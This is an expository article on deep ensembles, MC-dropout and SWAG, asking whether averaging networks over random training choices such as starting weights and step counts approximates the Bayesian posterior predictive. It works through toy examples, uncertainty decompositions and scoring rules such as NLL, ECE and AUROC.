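# Deep ensembles, MC-dropout and SWAG as averages over training randomness

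## Predictive uncertainty and how it is scored

Deep ensembles, MC-dropout and SWAG estimate how uncertain a neural network's prediction is by averaging the outputs of many versions of the network. A deep ensemble is a set of copies trained from different random starts. MC-dropout switches off random units of one trained network at prediction time and repeats the prediction many times. SWAG fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights that a network passes through late in training, then draws new networks from it. Much of the demand for such estimates comes from fields like medicine and driving. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that nobody in these fields may question a network that is 95% confident in the wrong class, whereas a human has the chance to step in if the network reports high uncertainty.

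A network can label an ultrasound scan benign with probability 0.97, then label the same scan malignant after being retrained on the same data with a different random seed. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They trained 50 models for each of 20 pairings of a medical dataset with a network design, and within a pairing they varied only the random starting weights of the last layer. The 50 models failed to agree on 1.2% of the samples for blood-cell images under one design, and on 50% for breast ultrasound under another. The same problem occurs with ordinary photographs. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained networks on ImageNet, a large photo-classification benchmark. Every run reached about 76% accuracy, but any two runs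 disagreed on about 15% of the test images.

Training a network many times and keeping the best run mostly doesn't work. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 94.42% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with some runs reaching above 95%. But when the test images were split into two halves, the correlation between a run's accuracy on one half and its accuracy on the other nearly disappeared with longer training, which suggests that the best runs were lucky on those particular images.

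So people average the runs instead. Farina, Phillips and Richmond (2021), in *Intrinsic uncertainties and where to find them*, argue that this average, in each of the three methods, approximates an integral over some choice made in producing the network, such as its starting weights. Even if they are right, it remains open whether the average is close to what Bayesian inference would give.

### What training leaves to chance

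A neural network computes a function f(x; θ) of an input x. The weights θ are a list of numbers, often millions of them. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers in the training data D. Training begins at random weights and lowers the loss by stochastic gradient descent: take a small random batch of examples, compute the gradient of the loss on that batch, and step against it,

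θ ← θ − α · ∇(loss on the batch),

then repeat, often many thousands of times. The step size α is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that someone picks before training and that gradient descent does not adjust. The batch size is another. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, and so it fixes the starting weights, the order of the batches and any random cropping or flipping of images.

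Bhojanapalli and colleagues separated some of these sources of randomness on CIFAR-10. With everything free to vary on a CPU, two runs disagreed on 8.0% of test images. Fixing the batch order alone reduced disagreement only to 7.9%, fixing the starting weights alone reduced it to 5.7%, and fixing both eliminated it. On a GPU, runs still disagreed on 3.7% of images with both fixed, because the hardware is not deterministic.

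### The predictive integral

Ideally one would have a probability for each possible output y at a new input x, allowing for the fact that nobody knows the right weights. Probability theory supplies it:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ.

The term p(y|x, θ) is the prediction of the network with weights θ, and the posterior p(θ|D) is the plausibility of those weights given the data D. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to p(D|θ) p(θ). The prior p(θ) is the plausibility of the weights before any data, and is often a broad Gaussian around zero. The likelihood p(D|θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the training answers. Averaging the predictions over every value of θ, each weighted by its posterior probability, gives the predictive distribution p(y|x, D). Averaging over an unknown quantity in this way is called marginalisation.

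As a toy example, suppose the weights have only two possible settings, A and B, with equal prior probability, and the likelihood of A is twice that of B. The posterior is then 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If A gives a scan a 0.9 chance of being malignant and B gives it 0.3, the predictive probability is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. An unweighted average of the two predictions is 0.6.

Ordinary training keeps one setting of the weights. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe this as replacing the posterior with a single spike at its highest point. If the posterior is already very narrow, this barely changes the predictions. But they argue that the posterior is usually wide for modern networks, because very different weights fit the training data about equally well and still disagree on new inputs.

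Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of realistic size. The standard substitute is a Monte Carlo average: draw K settings of the weights at random from the posterior and average their predictions,

p(y|x, D) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ p(y|x, θₖ).

If the θₖ are drawn from the posterior, the average converges to the integral as K grows. But sampling from the posterior is very hard, so in practice the θₖ come from some other distribution q(θ). Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, write many methods in this form, including deep ensembles, dropout and SWAG, and only q differs between them. Adding members brings the average closer to the integral under q, so it does not correct the error that arises when q is far from the posterior.

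Wilson and Izmailov reply that the goal is an accurate predictive distribution, not a faithful sample of weights. Two draws that compute nearly the same function are redundant, so a few well-separated networks could approximate that distribution better than many faithful draws from one small region. This is reasonable as numerical analysis, but someone still has to check the approximation against the true integral.

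### Noise and ignorance

A prediction's aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome, and it remains even when the true input-output relation is known. Its epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that relation, and more data or better modelling could reduce it. Paying for more labels therefore makes no sense where the remaining uncertainty is all noise.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, give two ways of separating the parts. For regression, where the output is a number, they use the law of total variance:

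total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means.

The average of the networks' predicted variances counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their predicted means counts as epistemic. Suppose network A predicts a mean of 10 with variance 1, and network B predicts a mean of 14 with variance 3. The aleatoric part is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Each mean is 2 away from their average of 12, so the epistemic part is 2² = 4, and the total variance is 6.

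For classification they use entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero for a certain prediction and, with two classes and logarithms to base 2, reaches 1 bit at fifty-fifty. The split is

H(average prediction) − average of the members' H = mutual information.

The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the members' predictions is the aleatoric part. The difference is the epistemic part. It equals the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much one would expect to learn about the label by finding out which weights are right. If two networks both predict probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for two classes, the total entropy and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero. If one network instead predicts 0.9 and 0.1 and the other predicts 0.1 and 0.9, the average prediction is still 0.5 and 0.5 and the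 total is still 1 bit, but each network's entropy is only 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Someone who sees only the average prediction cannot tell the two cases apart.

Depeweg and colleagues tested whether the split is useful. They fitted a Bayesian network to 750 points from a noisy sine curve, with the points bunched in three places and sparse between them. The epistemic part was highest where data was sparse, while total uncertainty did not identify those regions. They then used each measure to choose which points to label next. Choosing by the epistemic part gave clearly better predictions than choosing by the total on two of three toy problems, and made little difference on the third.

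These are small problems, and the split has since drawn heavy criticism. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) compares two states of belief about a yes-or-no outcome. In the first, every probability of "yes" between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, which is the usual way to express complete ignorance. In the second, the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, with even odds. Total entropy is 1 bit in both, but mutual information is only about 0.28 bits in the first and 1 bit in the second, which seems backwards for a measure of ignorance.

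*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) points out that the members' average entropy is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and that this estimate can be very inaccurate on a finite dataset. The paper also shows that the right measure of uncertainty depends on how predictions are scored: variance for squared error and entropy for the log score.

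Ensemble members can also make the same mistakes. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained a deep ensemble on a synthetic curve that wiggles rapidly with almost no noise on the left and flattens out with a lot of noise on the right. The ensemble missed the wiggles. Its epistemic estimate stayed low there while its noise estimate rose to absorb the error, so the split attributed a modelling failure to noise in the data. Lockfisch and colleagues likewise found medical images that their models consistently got wrong, and no measure of disagreement can flag those.

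Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, write the mutual information for an ensemble as an average over seeds, with the training data held fixed. This measures how much the label prediction depends on the seed. Whether it is a good proxy for dependence on unknown weights is an empirical question.

### What the scores reward

Nobody observes the true predictive distribution for a real photograph, so researchers score predictions against outcomes. The most common score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the log of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome, averaged over test cases. Lower values are better. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for the correct class scores 0.11, a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6. NLL is a proper score, meaning that predicting the true probabilities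 minimises it on average.

NLL depends on both accuracy and calibration, so an improvement could come from either or both. Ashukha and colleagues found that it correlates strongly with accuracy (above 0.86). It also depends on the temperature, a constant that divides the network's raw outputs before they are converted to probabilities. Tuning the temperature on held-out data can change which method ranks first, so they recommend tuning it for each method before comparing them.

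Averaging also lowers NLL because the negative logarithm is convex. The NLL of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average NLL of the members. If one member gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their average NLL is 1.20, while the averaged prediction of 0.5 has an NLL of 0.69. This holds however the members were produced, so a better NLL than that of a typical single network is very weak evidence that an ensemble resembles a posterior.

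Calibration is a narrower property. A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases where it reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n test cases:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |accuracy in bin m − confidence in bin m|.

Calibration error measures only how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. With ten equally common classes, a model that assigns 10% to every class on every image has zero calibration error, but it is useless because it can't tell the classes apart. The measured error also depends on how the confidence values are binned.

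Wilson and Izmailov call the neglect of epistemic uncertainty the fundamental reason networks are overconfident. This looks too strong for familiar inputs, where tuning the temperature of a single network removes much of the overconfidence without any averaging. Their claim is more plausible for inputs unlike the training data, where Gillis and Trappenberg note that a network calibrated this way can still be confidently wrong.

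Detecting unfamiliar inputs tests that situation directly. For example, researchers train a network on CIFAR-10, then mix in photographs of house numbers and check whether its uncertainty is higher on the foreign images. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. AUROC depends only on how the images are ranked, so a model whose uncertainties are all ten times too small gets the same score as one whose uncertainties are the right size.

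In regression, by contrast, an uncertainty that is too small can be ruinous. If the predictive distribution is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a prediction that misses by e has

NLL = ½ log(2πσ²) + e²/(2σ²).

The squared error is divided by the predicted variance, so the penalty explodes as σ shrinks.

| Predicted standard deviation | NLL when the error is 0 | NLL when the error is 3 |
|---|---|---|
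| 0.1 | −1.4 | 448.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Under the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, an error of 3 gives a loss of about 18.2 when the predicted standard deviation σ is 0.5 and about 2.7 when it is 2. Predicting 0.5 instead of 2 lowers the loss by about 1.4 when the mean is exactly right, so it takes more than eleven exact predictions to offset the extra loss from one error of 3. Overstating σ adds very little loss by comparison.

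Some methods take their predictive variance only from disagreement between ensemble members. Farina and colleagues, for example, use the spread of the members' outputs around their mean, with no term for noise. If two networks predict 10.0 and 10.2, the standard deviation is 0.1, and an outcome of 13.1 has a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of about 449. Adding a noise variance of 2 would reduce the NLL to about 3.5. When the predicted variance is this much too small for the real errors, anything that pushes the members further apart will lower the NLL, even if the extra spread is unrelated to the posterior.

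## Training choices treated as random variables

Once every choice in a training run has a value, the run can end in only one place. Farina and colleagues build their argument on this. Let A_h be one step of the training algorithm with hyperparameters h, which here include the step size, the batch size and the order of the batches. A run that starts at weights θ₀ and takes t steps ends at the weights A_h^t(θ₀). The distribution of the final weights therefore has no spread at all:

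p(θ|D, t, h, θ₀) = δ(θ − A_h^t(θ₀)).

The symbol δ stands for a point mass, which puts all the probability on one value. (This ignores GPU hardware noise.)

Nobody has much reason to prefer one random start to another, so Farina and colleagues treat the choices as random variables and average over them. For the starting weights this gives

p(θ|D, t, h) = ∫ δ(θ − A_h^t(θ₀)) p(θ₀) dθ₀.

A draw from this distribution is the final weights of a network trained for t steps from a random start. A deep ensemble of five networks is five such draws. Treating other training choices as random leads to other methods, including two that combine choices. MultiSWAG runs SWAG from several starts, and hyperparameter ensembles vary settings like the step size as well as the start.

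| What varies | Average | Method said to approximate it | What someone must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights θ₀ | ∫ δ(θ − A_h^t(θ₀)) p(θ₀) dθ₀ | Deep ensemble | p(θ₀), usually a standard initialiser |
| Step t | Mean of δ(θ − A_h^τ(θ₀)) over late steps τ | SWAG | The step at which averaging begins |
| Model family F | ∫ (prediction under F) p(F) dF | MC-dropout | p(F); for dropout, the chance of keeping each weight |
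| θ₀ and t | The mean over late steps, integrated over p(θ₀) | MultiSWAG | p(θ₀) and the step at which averaging begins |
| θ₀ and hyperparameters h | ∫∫ δ(θ − A_h^t(θ₀)) p(θ₀) p(h) dθ₀ dh | Hyperparameter ensemble | p(θ₀) and p(h) |

The average over steps contains a misprint in the original. Farina and colleagues write A_h^t(θ₀) inside the sum, with the final step t where the running index τ belongs. Every term is then the same point mass, and the "average" is just the last set of weights, which is ordinary training again. The correct form is

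p(θ|D, h, θ₀) = lim(t→∞) (1/(t − τ̄)) Σ δ(θ − A_h^τ(θ₀)),

with τ running from τ̄, the step at which averaging begins, up to t. Their MultiSWAG formula has the same slip. The surrounding text makes it clear that they mean the whole trajectory, so nothing else in the argument depends on it.

The average over model families has a more serious problem. Under the rules of probability, each family should be weighted by p(F|D), its probability given the data, which is proportional to p(D|F) p(F). Farina and colleagues weight it by p(F) instead. This ignores the information the data carry about which family is right, so a family that explains them terribly keeps its full prior weight. MC-dropout likewise draws its masks with fixed probabilities, however badly a particular mask fits the training data. Using prior weights would be harmless for a random start, because the data carry no information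 about which start the computer drew.

### Two meanings of p(θ|D)

The algebra is fine for θ₀, h and t, but θ changes meaning partway through. In the predictive integral, θ is the unknown setting of the weights that describes the data, and p(θ|D) is its posterior, but in the point mass θ is the final weights of one training run.

Suppose θ means the unknown weights behind the data. The training choices t, h and θ₀ then add no information about θ beyond what D provides, so p(θ|D, t, h, θ₀) = p(θ|D), which is a broad distribution. The point mass therefore can't be a conditional version of the posterior. Averaging point masses over θ₀, h and t gives the distribution of training outcomes, which is the distribution over final weights when the training choices are drawn at random, rather than the posterior.

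Farina and colleagues also make the weaker claim that averaging should give better estimates than a single point mass. This is quite plausible, but it doesn't require the two distributions to be the same.

The distribution of trained weights can differ greatly from the Bayesian posterior, as a small example shows. Suppose a network has one weight with a uniform prior between 0 and 3, and training starts at a uniformly random value in the same range. A ridge in the loss at 2 separates two basins. Basin A runs from 0 to 2 and slopes down to a floor of width 0.1. Basin B runs from 2 to 3 and slopes down to a floor of width 0.3. The floors are equally deep, and the likelihood is close to zero everywhere else.

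Two-thirds of the starts lie in A, so two-thirds of the runs end there. The posterior depends only on prior times likelihood, so the long slope leading into A adds nothing to it. Since B has three times as much floor, it holds three-quarters of the posterior mass. Now let the networks in A give a scan a 0.9 chance of being malignant, and let those in B give it 0.2:

average over runs = 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.67

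average over the posterior = 1/4 × 0.9 + 3/4 × 0.2 ≈ 0.38.

A doctor who orders a biopsy when the predicted probability is at least 50% would order one under the ensemble average but not under the posterior average. Training more networks only brings the ensemble average closer to 0.67. The problem can't be detected from the disagreement between networks either, since the standard deviation of the predictions is similar, about 0.33 across runs and 0.30 under the posterior.

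Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, prove a general version of the result for runs. If the loss has countably many local minima mᵢ, then the final weights of a long run follow the distribution

Σᵢ Q₀(Θᵢ) δ(θ − mᵢ),

where Θᵢ is the set of starts that lead to mᵢ and Q₀(Θᵢ) is the probability of starting in that set. The depth of the minimum appears nowhere in this formula. A poor minimum that catches many starts outweighs an excellent one that catches few. The proof simplifies matters, because real networks have continuous families of minima, but Wild and colleagues say the dependence on the starting distribution remains. They conclude that a deep ensemble is "not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense of the word". For posterior sampling, by contrast, *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization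 and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives the chance of landing in a particular minimum as proportional to the posterior integrated over the bowl around it.

Bayesian statisticians run into the same problem with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods designed to move through weight space and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. When high-probability regions lie far apart, a chain can stay stuck in the region where it began. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, warn that averaging such chains equally is generally unjustified, and that the result can depend strongly on the starting points. In one of their examples, four of eight chains got stuck in the wrong region.

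They don't think the exact posterior is always the right target, though. They drew 100 points from an even mixture of two humps, centred at 10 and −10, and fitted a model that allows only one hump. Almost all of the posterior mass went to the hump at 10, so the posterior missed half the data. They then chose the weights by cross-validation, which scores predictions on held-out points. That hump's weight was then 0.52, and the predictions were much better. So when the model is wrong, 0.67 could be a better forecast than 0.38. But this would be luck, because the sizes of the catchments don't measure how well each basin predicts.

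### When the two distributions agree

Training produces posterior samples in some special cases, but these usually need more randomness than a deep ensemble has. Suppose an unknown number θ has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and we observe it once, as y = 2, with noise of variance 1. The posterior has mean 1 and variance 1/2. Ordinary training minimises (2 − θ)², so every run ends at 2 and the ensemble has no spread.

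To get the right answer, draw θ₀ from the prior, add fresh noise to the observation to get y′, and minimise

(y′ − θ)² + (θ − θ₀)².

The minimum is at (y′ + θ₀)/2. Over many repetitions, this has mean (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, the same as the posterior given by Bayes' rule. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses this method, called sample-then-optimise, for models with many weights. The method is exact when the output is linear in the weights and the noise is Gaussian.

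Extremely wide neural networks behave during training as if they were linear in their weights. According to He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, the outputs of a plain ensemble of such networks follow a Gaussian distribution when the width is infinite and the loss is squared error, but this distribution isn't a posterior. The random starting functions have one covariance and training corrects them according to another, because the hidden layers take part in the correction without contributing a matching share of the starting variance.

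Training only the last layer removes the mismatch but leaves the hidden layers at their random initial values. He et al. prefer to add to each network a random function that training never changes, which supplies the missing variance. In the limit of infinite width, each member is then an exact posterior sample for noiseless data. With noisy data, they must also perturb the targets and pull the weights towards a random draw, much as in the one-number example. They prove that the modified ensemble is more conservative than the standard one in this limit, so the standard one is overconfident relative to their posterior.

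Another remedy is to add noise throughout training. Wild and colleagues show that if the loss is the negative log-likelihood, adding a prior term to the loss and Gaussian noise of the right size to each update makes the distribution of the weights converge to the posterior from any starting point. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics. In the two-basin example, the noise occasionally pushes the weight over the ridge, and the probabilities of being in A and B eventually settle at a ratio of 1 to 3.

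"Eventually" may be an extremely long time, because crossings are rare when the noise is tiny and never happen without noise. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) states this in terms of two limits, whose order can change the result. Removing the noise and then training forever gives the end point of plain gradient descent, while training forever and then removing the noise gives the low-noise limit of the posterior.

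Wild and colleagues also compared ordinary ensembles with noisy ones on eight regression datasets, and neither was consistently better. They explain this with a toy loss that has 2,000 minima. Of 20 runs, 16 ended in a minimum that no other run reached, and the noisy runs finished in nearly the same places as the plain ones. This probably explains why the methods are hard to tell apart on benchmarks, but a noisy run that never leaves its first basin hasn't sampled the posterior either.

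The two-basin example has a similar difficulty on a small scale. With five networks, the ensemble average has a standard error of about 0.15, so a gap of 0.29 from the posterior average is easy to miss. The standard error falls to 0.03 with 100 networks.

### Gradient descent as a sampler

Before the 2021 framework, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams treated repeated training runs as draws from a distribution in *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference* (2015). They call the distribution of the weights after t steps from a random start q_t, and treat it as an approximation to the posterior. It starts as broad as the initial distribution and narrows during training. Their approach is therefore to choose a suitable value of t, whereas Farina and colleagues average over t.

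In the one-number example, suppose the starting values are drawn from the prior and gradient descent on the squared error moves each one halfway to 2. The approximation then has the correct mean, 1, but its variance is 1/4, half the correct value. Stopping earlier would correct the variance but make the mean too low.

Maclaurin and colleagues calculate how much each training step shrinks the distribution to estimate a lower bound on the probability of the data under the model. On a dataset of Boston house prices, the bound peaked at about the same step as performance on held-out data, so they could have used it to decide when to stop training. The bound was a poor guide to network size. On handwritten digits, it began to fall beyond 30 hidden units, while the likelihood of the test data was highest at 300. They concede that gradient descent moves toward the posterior's peaks but does nothing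 else to approximate the posterior well, and that the distribution collapses onto a small part of the posterior early in training.

This makes the results of Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, rather surprising. They compared two probabilities for each function f that fits the training set S perfectly:

- P_B(f|S), the chance of getting f by drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit S
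- P_SGD(f|S), the chance that gradient descent from a random start ends at f.

"Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost" defines a function by the labels it gives to a small test set, usually 100 images, so two networks with very different weights count as the same function if their labels match. The main experiment trained a network with two hidden layers a million times on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, stopping each run at the first pass through the data with no training errors. The Bayesian comparison used a Gaussian process, which matches the random network in the limit of infinite width and allows direct sampling from the posterior.

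Of the about 10³⁰ possible functions for labelling 100 images, the same few tens accounted for 90% of the probability under both gradient descent and Bayesian sampling with a Gaussian process. The 913 functions found in both samples covered 97.7% of the gradient-descent probability and 99.96% of the Bayesian probability. Average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The match also held roughly for other optimisers, clothing images and film reviews.

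Mingard and colleagues offer a heuristic explanation. If the volumes of weight space belonging to different functions vary by many orders of magnitude, then training will probably reach a function with an enormous volume from most random initialisations. This implies that the match between the optimiser's probabilities and the Bayesian ones should weaken when volumes are more even. It did weaken when they randomised 20% of the training labels and used a test set of 50 images. The functions found by both methods still covered 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. Test error was 13.4% for the optimiser and 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

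This is strong evidence that the bias towards simple, accurate functions mostly exists before training begins, but much weaker evidence about uncertainty estimates. Mingard and colleagues report that the two probabilities for a function typically agree within a factor of ten. In the two-basin example, basin A has a probability of 0.67 under one distribution and 0.25 under the other, a factor of less than three. That would look like excellent agreement on their plots, yet it moves the prediction from 0.67 to 0.38. They also compared hard labels rather than predicted probabilities, which hides differences in confidence. This probably partly reconciles their results with the proof by He and colleagues that wide ensembles aren't posterior samples.

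Batch size and learning rate also matter. With a different loss and the Adam optimiser, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order, which is fair for their question of why networks generalise at all. But the posterior doesn't depend on batch size, so at most one of these settings can reproduce it exactly.

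*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports a similar match for two variants of gradient descent learning a Boolean function, but also possible signs of divergence. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), a Bayesian calculation reproduced the dominant behaviour of networks trained from 1,000 different initialisations and training sets, again with smaller deviations due to tuning.

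Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to explain the match from the dynamics of late training. They model the weights as diffusing through a porous material, where the shape of the loss surface determines how easily they move. Their steady state within a region is

p(θ) ∝ exp(−γ L(θ)/D_ξ),

where L is the loss, γ sets the strength of the pull downhill and D_ξ is the local rate of diffusion. If L is the log loss, this is a likelihood raised to some power, so it resembles a posterior that takes the data more or less seriously than Bayes' rule would. Areas that gradient descent can't easily reach get less probability than they would under the posterior.

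The derivation assumes large batches, late training and a diffusion rate that is roughly constant within the region. It improves on earlier theory that treated each minimum as a quadratic bowl, an assumption that Hennick and De Baerdemacker point out is false for neural networks in general. (Farina and colleagues' remark that the average over steps is Gaussian in the limit probably needs the same quadratic assumption.) However, the derivation does not fully explain Mingard and colleagues' results, because their networks mostly stopped training as soon as they made no training errors, long before any steady state. Mingard and colleagues prefer an explanation based on which functions a search is likely to reach first.

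### Conventions and beliefs

A prior is supposed to express someone's beliefs, but people usually choose the starting distribution p(θ₀) for engineering reasons. Farina and colleagues give the example of the Glorot uniform distribution, which draws each weight from an interval chosen to keep signals from shrinking or growing too much as they pass through the layers. People use it for that effect, not because they think the true weights lie in that interval. Switching to another initialiser may change the distribution of training outcomes even though nobody has learned anything about the world.

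There is still a decent case for treating p(θ₀) as a belief about the functions that the weights define, rather than about the weights themselves. Mingard and colleagues find that random weights are vastly more likely to give simple functions than complicated ones, and someone who expects the world to be fairly simple could sincerely hold such a prior. The details of the initialiser might not matter much, since Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasonable choices gave similar distributions over functions. But *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports that the overall scale does matter, with a larger spread in the weights making complex functions much more probable.

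Maclaurin and colleagues recommend drawing the starting weights from the prior and then training on the likelihood alone, without a separate penalty for the prior. Any weight that doesn't affect the fit then keeps exactly its prior distribution, as it should under Bayes' rule. For weights that do affect the fit, starting from the prior isn't enough to match the Bayesian posterior. In the two-basin example, the starting weights came exactly from the prior, and the average over runs was still 0.67.

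p(h) is harder to interpret as a belief about the weights. A step size appears in neither the prior nor the likelihood, so changing it does not change the posterior. Farina and colleagues choose batches uniformly because this keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, and they suggest finding distributions for the step size and batch size by hyperparameter optimisation. In their image experiment, they drew the initial learning rate uniformly between 0.04 and 0.06, a range that does not seem to correspond to any fact about photographs.

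The distribution p(h) could plausibly represent a belief about which settings produce networks that predict well on new data. Engineers have such beliefs, supported by years of experience. But such a belief should change when a setting predicts badly on held-out data, whereas an average under a fixed p(h) gives that setting the same weight as before. Choosing the weights by cross-validation, as Yao and colleagues do, would reduce that setting's weight.

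## Deep ensembles: averaging over starting weights

The recipe for a deep ensemble is short. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend training five networks of the same design, each from its own random start and each on the full training set. Every network outputs a probability distribution, and training minimises a proper score such as the NLL. For classification, the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the M members' probabilities:

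p(y|x) = (1/M) Σₘ p(y|x, θₘ).

For regression, each network outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². An average of different Gaussians is not itself Gaussian, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues substitute a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance:

μ = (1/M) Σₘ μₘ,  σ² = (1/M) Σₘ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ².

This is the variance given by the law of total variance, so it includes the members' noise estimates as well as their disagreement. On 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, five networks trained on squared error, with disagreement as the only measure of uncertainty, did worse than networks that also learned a noise variance.

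Most of the benefit comes from the first few networks. On ImageNet, going from one network to five cut the NLL from 0.959 to 0.809 and the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%. Five more networks only brought these down to 0.789 and 18.7%.

The networks differ in more than their starting weights, because each one also goes through the training data in its own random order. If b is the batch order, the distribution of training outcomes that the ensemble samples is

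∫∫ δ(θ − A_{h,b}^t(θ₀)) p(θ₀) p(b) dθ₀ db.

Farina and colleagues average over θ₀ with b fixed, which strictly requires training every network on the same batches in the same order. In practice, letting the order vary probably changes little, since fixing it barely reduced disagreement in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' runs.

Every member trains on the same dataset. Bagging, a common way to diversify an ensemble, instead trains each member on a random resample of the dataset, drawn with replacement. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse. Without resampling, though, the members' disagreement doesn't reflect how predictions would change if someone had collected a different training set.

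### A huge integral and a handful of points

Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, ask people to stop calling deep ensembles non-Bayesian, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do. The predictive integral is over millions of weights, but people can usually evaluate the network at only 10 to 100 settings of those weights. With so few, Wilson and Izmailov prefer settings that represent a lot of posterior mass and make different predictions from one another over settings drawn at random from the posterior. Retraining from random starts roughly finds such settings, because gradient descent often ends near the centre of a large basin and separate runs typically end in different basins. Many standard Bayesian approximations instead fit one Gaussian around one solution, where the predictions barely vary.

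The two-basin example shows that the points don't have to be posterior samples. Two networks, one from each basin, give the exact posterior average of 0.38 when their predictions of 0.9 and 0.2 are weighted by the basins' posterior masses of 1/4 and 3/4. Two random draws from the posterior would land in the same basin 62.5% of the time and miss the other.

But the weighting did a lot of work there. A rule for numerical integration has points and coefficients:

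∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ ≈ Σₖ cₖ p(y|x, θₖ),

where cₖ is the posterior mass of the region that θₖ represents. A deep ensemble sets every coefficient to 1/M. With one network from each basin, that gives 0.55 instead of 0.38.

Wilson and Izmailov respond that it is "absurd" to think numerical integration needs unequal weights. This seems backwards, because Simpson's rule, the standard textbook method, weights the midpoint of an interval four times as heavily as each end. Equal weights are natural when the points are random draws from the posterior, which is the interpretation Wilson and Izmailov are trying to avoid.

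Their other, better reply is that the members all reach nearly the same loss and the posterior has a similar shape around each of them, so their masses should be roughly equal. But tiny differences in loss or basin width have exponential effects on mass. If one network's average training NLL is 0.001 lower than another's over 50,000 examples, its likelihood is e⁵⁰ times higher, or about 5 × 10²¹. If one basin is 1% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is about 21,000 times larger. Wilson and Izmailov themselves argued in 2020 that flat regions dominate the Bayesian average because they take up so much volume in high dimensions, which is hard to reconcile with weighting every basin equally.

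Training could do some of the weighting if runs end in large basins more often than in small ones. Mingard and colleagues' results suggest that something like this happens, at least to within a factor of ten. However, this justification treats the ensemble as a rough posterior sample, so the errors from sampling the wrong distribution apply again.

### Priors, votes and limits

Wilson and Izmailov reject as false another complaint, that deep ensembles have no prior. They argue that each member maximises the posterior, because the usual penalty on large weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior. This is true of ensembles trained with such a penalty, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained on the likelihood and mentioned a prior only as a possible extension. Even with a penalty, the prior affects only the location and height of the peaks. The ensemble still gives each member a weight of 1/M,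 whatever the prior implies about the mass around its peak.

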